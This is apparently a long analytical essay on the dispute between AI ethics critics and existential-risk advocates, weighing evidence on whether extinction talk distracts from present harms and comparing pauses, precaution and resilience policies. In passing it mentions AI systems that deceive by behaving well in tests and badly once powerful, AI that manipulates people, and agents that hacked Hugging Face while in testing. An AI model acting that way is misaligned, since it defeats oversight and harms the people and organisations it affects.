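The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, responded on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They accused the letter's supporters of fearmongering about imaginary digital minds while ignoring people whom AI was already hurting. They named three continuing harms: companies exploit workers and take data to build their products, synthetic media reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and power is concentrating in a few hands.

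They also wanted the people affected to have a say, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies take for profit. They called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for their products' output.

Gebru and colleagues' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The letter asked for audits and liability, and they themselves praised its call for ways to tell real content from synthetic. But it overlooked the workers, migrants and artists they list.

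Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The argument behind her remark is that AI's present harms fall mainly on people with little power, and that a just society helps those people first. The argument doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who gives priority to the worst off will probably work on fairness whatever they think about the odds of a more extreme event.

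*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports another criticism, that elites focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone else first. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which deal with the dangers the companies regard as catastrophic. It argues that the AI safety movement's idea of catastrophe has shaped these frameworks, and that the movement doesn't consider racism against Black people, or any other social harm, catastrophic enough to address. A company could deal with discrimination in its other policies, but if only dangers it classes as catastrophic can delay a product, discrimination won't delay one.

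Häggström suggests that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculation, and it doesn't answer the argument for putting present harms first. A better answer is that extinction would kill the worst off too. Poor people also have very little influence over whether a few companies take that risk, so existential risk is partly a question of justice. Someone who gives priority to the worst off should give extra weight to present harms, but they can't leave a catastrophe out of the comparison.

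### The ideologies Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL

*Whose Safety?* draws on the 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres argue that a particular set of ideologies motivates the race to build AGI. They call it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven overlapping movements. Torres, a former longtermist, describes them in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru:

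- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement.
- Singularitarians emphasize the intelligence explosion.
- Cosmists want to colonize space and eventually re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists try to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good.
- Longtermists give great weight to the far future.

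Torres traces the connection to eugenics. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Some went further and asked why people should perfect humanity if they could create something superior. From the 1970s, genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to do this, and modern transhumanism emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenics movement remain common among people who want to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their further claim that the AGI movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

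On this account, people who fear AGI and people who want to build it faster share an ideology. Torres says both groups look forward to a future of digital minds spread through space and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. If this ideology made extinction a public concern, people who don't share it have less reason to accept its priorities.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, share assumptions that outsiders may miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who believes AI might kill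 everyone within 30 years has a reason to worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

That is true of large risks, but philosophy matters more when a risk is tiny. Brennan replies that hardly anyone who works on AI risk thinks the chance is as low as one in a billion.

Häggström, more harshly, accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and of misleading readers by leaving out the end of Geoffrey Hinton's remark about smarter machines and bias, where Hinton says that people urgently need to confront bias. But Häggström admits that some facts fit Torres's account. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction and kept racing to develop AI.

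The history may help explain who paid for early research on AI risk and why certain futures appealed to them. It can't show whether a misaligned system could kill people. It is more relevant to the questions of what counts as a good future and who decides, which Cremer and Kemp raise without accusing anyone of eugenics.

### Talk of extinction serves AI companies

Many critics think the companies benefit when people talk about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues find versions of this argument in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and remarks by Gebru, and they reconstruct it in two steps:

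1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does now.

They dispute both steps. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down the dangers of their products, so exaggerating the dangers of AI would be an odd strategy. Even if all the effects were real, money and attention might grow for both kinds of problem.

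Some of the paper's evidence is thin. It mentions that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's AI "unacceptable", but this shows only that Google responded to one embarrassment. It also cites a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, but a company could do that and still find talk of distant dangers useful. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper does concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to reduce existential risk, so people may have to choose between the two.

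Both sides cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues treat it as an example of existential risk shaping policy. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and that he signed other bills on present problems such as deepfakes. It is hard to see how SB 1047 would have served the industry.

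Companies can also benefit when people dismiss the risk of extinction. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Their jobs don't make them wrong, and neither do the jobs of executives who warn of catastrophe.

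Marcus makes a version of the argument without accusing anyone of pretending. He thinks the thread Jacob Coxon posted on X helped show what people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe. In his view, a decade of warnings has still made those companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that a technology could end the world and conclude that it must be extraordinarily valuable. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of better products. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether the warnings also reduce concern about present harms.

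### The critics disagree with one another

Marcus and the business professor Ethan Mollick both complained in autumn 2026 that talk of extinction was a distraction, but they have little else in common. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," Mollick told Axios in an interview published on 2 November. *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026) reports his concern that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also wants more discussion of the benefits, since AI is damaging schools but might become a tutor for everyone.

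Marcus rejects the idea of extinction by 2030, though he expects superintelligence to exist eventually. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it would kill everyone, and he thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work. He is much more worried that AI companies are gaining too much power.

Gebru and colleagues would probably find Mollick too friendly to the industry. They say the race to build larger systems is a series of choices driven by profit, and they want regulation to shape those choices. Floridi agrees that worrying about extinction is a distraction, but he also considers it a harm not to use AI where it would help. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction, particularly research that also has immediate benefits, such as developing methods to detect when an AI system manipulates people.

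Putting present harms first can therefore lead to different policies. Mollick's advice would lead a government to help schools and employers use AI well, while Gebru's would lead it to restrict what AI companies can do.

### Could the two sides work together?

Häggström concluded that AI ethicists told safety researchers to be quiet more often than the reverse, though he had expected the two groups to be equally eager to silence each other. He says that when safety researchers complain, it is usually about being told to stop talking and hardly ever about ethicists' work. His evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from his own reading and conversations and he belongs mostly to the safety side.

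Häggström thinks the dispute should be about whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". Häggström agrees that if she is right, the money should go elsewhere, but he says critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for the danger. That claim was unfair to Richards and colleagues, who had already published a detailed case, and it is less true now that Thorstad has examined the theory of power-seeking step by step.

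Häggström still believes the longtermist argument, but he no longer likes using it in public, because talk of people thousands of years from now can make the problem sound remote. He advises his own side to say instead that AI might kill us and the people we love within years. This would answer one of Gebru's objections, since she and her co-authors associate concern about extinction with longtermism.

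He wants the two communities to unite against people who oppose most limits on AI. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote after ChatGPT's release that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them should be on the same side. Users had quickly found ways to make the chatbot produce racist slurs and drug recipes that its makers had tried to block. Alexander concluded that AI companies couldn't control their systems, and that nobody would get what they wanted until the companies could.

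This is a good basis for cooperation on systems that misbehave. It is much less help to an immigrant at a digital border wall or an artist whose work a company has taken, because in those cases the AI may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

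## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

The two communities could ally more easily if concern about extinction took no attention or resources from work on the harms AI already does, but many critics think it takes a great deal. For years, people mostly asserted or denied this distraction claim without looking for data. The claim can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

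| What extinction might draw away | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern | Warnings about extinction make people worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs |
| Research effort | Scientists leave work on present harms for work on extinction, or such work shrinks as the other grows |
| Money | Funders cut grants for work on present harms to pay for work on extinction |
| Political attention | Legislators and officials give present harms fewer hearings, bills or staff than they otherwise would |

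The relevant comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Work on present harms could grow every year and still grow more slowly than it would have in that case. An experiment can make this comparison directly, but experiments are much easier to run on newspaper readers than on parliaments or foundations.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, provide the most direct evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

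Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The third study included all three ratings.

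The table gives the estimated effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted P value is roughly how often chance would produce an effect this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
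| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
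| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimated effects for immediate risks were also positive, though only the one from the first study was clearly larger than chance would explain.

The exception is the impact rating in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Distraction might well produce this pattern, with people still expecting biased decisions and lost jobs but considering them less important next to the end of humanity. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. The range of effects consistent with that study's result, calculated from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The second study also differed from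 the third in that half its participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind. A small effect therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, saying that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks. That is true of the first study, but the increases in the third could easily be chance. The post is more convincing on the claim that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks. It notes that participants thought these risks more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two about equally, so the difference is mostly about probability.

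Ratings are also a poor measure of attention, because participants could give every danger the top score, whereas a person with one free evening has to choose which meeting to attend. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants rank risks and gave some the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to a real choice, but their article tests the distraction claim on the ratings. By early 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not of all the coverage.

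They are even less informative about legislators and funders. A legislator who takes both dangers seriously still has limited hours for hearings, and a foundation has a limited budget. Both also hear from advisers, lobbyists and applicants for years, while the participants read a few headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

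Another kind of test makes people choose between messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

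Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it reached fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Extinction seems to interest the public less than present harms do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true.

The method only ranks themes, however, so one has to come last even if every message persuades people. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether hearing about extinction made them care less about jobs.

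Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilize the public to demand regulation. They believe extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to obtain safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe.

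Their data on Google searches fit the ranking. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also increased after the warnings of spring 2023, though general interest in AI was growing anyway.

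The evidence on public concern is mostly against the claim that worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms. But it predates the spread of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, and months of such coverage may not have the same effect as five headlines.

### Research effort

Experts don't seem preoccupied with a single danger either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. The five-year limit probably favoured harms that have already begun.

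Researchers may not work on what they worry about, so a count of papers is a better test. *Whose Safety?* counts 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to sort them by title and abstract. The last row of this table is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Main subject | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
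| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

Safety research grew much faster than ethics research and overtook it, but ethics also grew, in number of papers and as a share of the total. Other research, such as work on making models faster or more accurate, shrank as a share. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 and stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research every year. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds a similar rise in a separate collection of 692 papers on AI bias, from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the statement on extinction.

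Critics can still point to a loss of standing for ethics research. In 2025, safety made up 6.4% of papers at the seven general conferences in the count, and ethics made up 4.2%. These figures leave out the three conferences devoted to ethics. Ethics is now the smaller of the two fields at the general conferences, even if it has not shrunk.

Much of the growth in safety research also has little direct connection with extinction. Of the safety papers, 72% study how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy systems, AI that schemes or deceives, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. *Whose Safety?* treats those 28 as the field's research on catastrophic risk. That is too narrow, since many people study the inside of models because they fear losing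 control of them. But companies also want chatbots that resist misuse, and they would pay for much of this work even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

The figures can't show how many young researchers would have chosen ethics if safety had not become fashionable. That would require following people's careers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the related question of how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

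In one study, 83.1% of co-authorships joined two people in the same camp, safety or ethics, compared with about half if people chose partners without regard to camp. This suggests a deep divide, although 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were mixed. The rest were 27% pure safety and 22% pure ethics.

It is hard to see where the mixed authors fit into the 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' co-authorships and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within the camp. For every 100 co-authorships between the camps, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

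(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the overall figure exactly, so the calculation can't include a third group. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. Either way, the headline figure doesn't show that half of the field has published on both subjects.

The keywords are also a problem, because the safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability". A paper whose abstract describes testing hiring software for racial bias could therefore be classed as mixed. *Whose Safety?* re-sorted 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, using a narrower definition centred on highly capable systems, and only 27.3% still counted as safety. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary models or about machine learning in general. The "safety" camp in the co-authorship study therefore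 includes many people who may have no opinion about extinction.

The study's abstract adds that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the underlying results are about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected people, regardless of who belongs to which camp.

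Their figures on distance are no more alarming, since an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Co-authorship chains of up to five steps connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one person from each camp, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

Even a deep separation between ethics and safety researchers would not show that one field displaces the other. Heart specialists and cancer specialists mostly publish apart, and that alone doesn't show whether one field grows at the other's expense. The co-authorship data could help if somebody tracked individual researchers from year to year and counted how many moved from ethics to safety and how many moved back.

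Research on present harms has not shrunk at these conferences. It might have grown faster without competition from research on extinction risk, and the counts leave out journals, preprints and work inside companies.

### Money

Private donors have paid for much of the work on existential risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to a small group of donors in the 2000s. There are still few donors. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes most of its grants to reduce existential risk from AI. He and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are among the first backers of another fund announced in 2026. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round at about $34 million, with 86% for AI.

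This money displaces work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have paid for such work, which seems doubtful. The fund exists to promote the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. If Tallinn stopped worrying about AI, he would probably give more to preventing pandemics or nuclear war before he paid for research on hiring software.

Grants to critics of present-day AI are a more direct test, and the early ones after the 2023 statement on extinction were larger than those before it. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023.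 That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

These examples are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show much else. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the decisions may predate the warnings. Two organizations are a tiny sample, and figures from 2023 can't show what happened in the next three years. ChatGPT made donors more interested in every aspect of AI, which could have hidden a shift from one cause to the other.

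Concern about extinction is more likely to take money from work on present harms where one budget covers both, as in a company with a single team for all the risks of its models, or a government research programme on "AI risk". Comparing how such budgets changed after spring 2023 would be a much better test than comparing donors who never had the same goals. Until someone does so, the claim that money is being diverted is unproven, and the available examples are weak evidence against it.

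### Political attention

Politicians' time is scarcer than the public's concern, so it is easiest to imagine extinction risk displacing present harms on political agendas. The clearest example is the summit on AI safety that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government said that it was not playing down problems such as bias and misinformation, and that national governments and existing international processes could deal with them better. That division of work is sensible if those processes get the attention they need, but the summit's agenda still left little room for organizations that campaign against biased software.

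AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes the complaint more generally in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence receive "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

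The safety policies of leading AI companies seem to fit this description, since most of them set no threshold for discrimination. *Whose Safety?* finds two exceptions. Nvidia's framework includes unlawful discrimination at scale, which triggers a mandatory review by an ethics committee, and the framework of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. To establish displacement, however, a critic would have to show that companies dropped or weakened their other rules when they wrote these policies.

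American politics in 2023 provides evidence against the idea that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, five months after the statement on extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that year on subjects such as deepfakes and privacy. Present harms had also gotten policymakers' attention earlier. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics had been unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention for such a new technology, and that government documents on AI very often included large sections on ethics.

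Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument. He now says he was wrong, in a comment on the Zurich study reproduced in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He thinks concern about extinction has not had the feared effect on either individual opinions or the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions have repeatedly benefited from each other since the 2023 executive order, although they are generally unwilling to work together. That is plausible, because a rule that makes companies test their models or open them to auditors can serve both.

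That post suggests that, if either concern weakens the other, attention to present harms weakens concern about extinction. According to the post, the American administration has come to dislike the word "safety" so much, partly because of its association with AI ethics, that officials are reluctant to listen to warnings about extinction. A commenter adds that the Zurich result doesn't show whether concern over present harms reduces concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer this for the public, since one of their groups read only about immediate harms.

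Both sides argue from examples, and each can find more. A proper test would count the hearings, bills and officials devoted to each kind of harm before and after spring 2023, and compare countries where extinction became a major political topic with countries where it didn't. The British summit shows that existential risk can dominate a particular agenda. The United States took up both subjects in the same year, but that doesn't show how much more it would have done about present harms if extinction had never come up.

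## Which preparations each view supports

A legislature that worries about both extinction and biased software still has to decide which measures to adopt. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't by itself justify any particular law or research programme. Anyone who proposes one also has to show that it would lower the risk, that it must begin before the danger is obvious, and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

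### From a danger to a measure

A response to a real danger can still be useless. If a government requires a licence to build powerful AI, terrorists can ignore the rule. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms but the real risks don't change.

The case for starting early depends on how long a measure takes and how much warning people will get. If a country needs ten years to protect its power grid and would have two years' warning of a serious attack, it has to start eight years before the warning. Societies are often slow to act even after a warning. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that people widely understood the harm of smoking for decades before society acted.

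Waiting for more evidence sometimes does little harm. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton use this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and research could settle whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this class, but not nuclear war.

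A speculative risk in this sense can still be large, and waiting for research makes sense only if the answer comes in time. The astronomers had seven years, but people might not have that long with an AI that behaved well in tests and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help catch it.

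Cost matters most for expensive measures. If we count only lives, a measure is worthwhile when

Δp > C/L

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of the disaster, L is the number of people it would kill, and C is the number of lives the same effort could save elsewhere. With 8 billion people at risk, a measure has to lower the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million if the same effort could save 800 lives elsewhere. If it could save 8 million, the measure has to lower the chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a sceptic might accept the first measure, though nobody could check such a small reduction.

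Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can price a policy from records of past car accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI risk have no such basis for their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 argument for preparing governments early, takes a similar approach. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and that how it would do so is deeply uncertain. It warns that delay has its own risks, even though uncertainty makes it tempting. A government could, for example, build up expert staff now, who would be useful whether the problem turned out to be a runaway system or a wave of fraud.

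### Precaution

People who want early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. In a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the policies this principle rules out depend on how many decisions one considers together.

Suppose each new AI system adds a 0.01% chance of extinction, and a regulator considers 1% too high. A single system is far below the limit and brings large benefits, so the principle permits its release and, on Vredenburgh's account, may even require it. But 500 such systems carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the same principle counts against releasing them all. There is no obvious place to stop, because one more release never seems to make a difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians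 to judge each decision separately, as they have with climate change.

A regulator could instead cap the total risk, as safety rules cap the radiation a worker may absorb in a year. The radiation limit works because a badge can measure the dose, but no instrument measures how much extinction risk a new model adds.

The principle is also hard to apply when caution is itself dangerous. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. If that outcome is likely enough to matter, the principle counts against both pausing and carrying on.

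Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to make governments ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees, but she sees a moral problem in planning for one, because a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a mere means to a ban. Without such a plan, humanity has to hope for an accident serious enough to change people's minds without destroying humanity.

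Accidents also give little warning of harms that build up slowly. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an early attempt. Its first step is to define the shocks a society should be able to withstand, and the second step is to look for the capacities that would help.

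### Bostrom: safety research and a late, short pause

Bostrom's arguments support safety research, tests whose results can delay a launch, and coordination among leading developers. They also support being able to pause briefly, ideally when a system is ready but not yet in wide use. He describes several ways to pause and strongly prefers some of them.

The most attractive way to pause is for the leading company to use up its lead. If it is four months ahead, it can spend four months on extra precautions without falling behind. No government needs new powers, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, unless the rival agrees to stop too. But Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months, so this wouldn't give the company much time.

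A government moratorium could last longer, perhaps too long. If it exempted national security, the work might move to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of somebody using AI to seize power. An international ban with strict inspections would close that loophole, but it could become permanent because research couldn't continue anywhere. If inspections were weak, the least cooperative countries would continue in secret. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

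Others who fear extinction want far more than this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Delay can also become a habit, with people repeatedly extending the pause a little longer.

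He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. It is a better argument for preparing a pause carefully. The few months when a pause would be most useful are not enough time for governments to train inspectors or agree on what should trigger it.

### Floridi: foresight and design

Floridi dismisses the argument that it is better to be safe than sorry about superintelligence. He objects to preparing for a danger without evidence that it is plausible, but he does not object to preparation itself, and he describes climate change as "our biggest existential threat". He wants ethical foresight and design, which means deciding what kind of digital society people should live in and shaping the technology accordingly.

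In his 2022 article he sets five aims for AI:

- It should help the environment and reduce evils such as poverty, disease and war.
- It should treat people as ends and never merely as means.
- Everyone should share the benefits of automation, and society should bear the costs.
- Its power to predict and influence behaviour should support people's freedom and dignity.
- It should make people more human.

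Inspecting a company for the last of these would be hard, but laws about systems in use could make some of the others legal duties. A legislature could require banks to explain automated refusals, restrict political advertising that exploits personal data, or tax the gains from automation to retrain workers. These examples are not Floridi's, but they fit his aims and don't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

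A law about how AI is used may apply too late. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they hacked Hugging Face, so a regulator looking only at finished products would have missed the danger. Floridi could also support rules for testing, since an agent needs no understanding to break into a company.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it will probably spread as earlier technologies such as electricity did, with people still in control. They take bioterrorism and cyberattacks seriously but consider a takeover by misaligned AI far more speculative. If they are right, discrimination, inequality and the erosion of democracy matter much more than a takeover.

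"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. It considers some measures worthwhile however AI develops, including protection for the free press, more technical experts in government, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Other measures, such as promoting competition by releasing models openly, help only if AI is a normal technology and could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

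That is sensible for most policies, which can be reversed, but a government can't recall an open model once people around the world have copied it.

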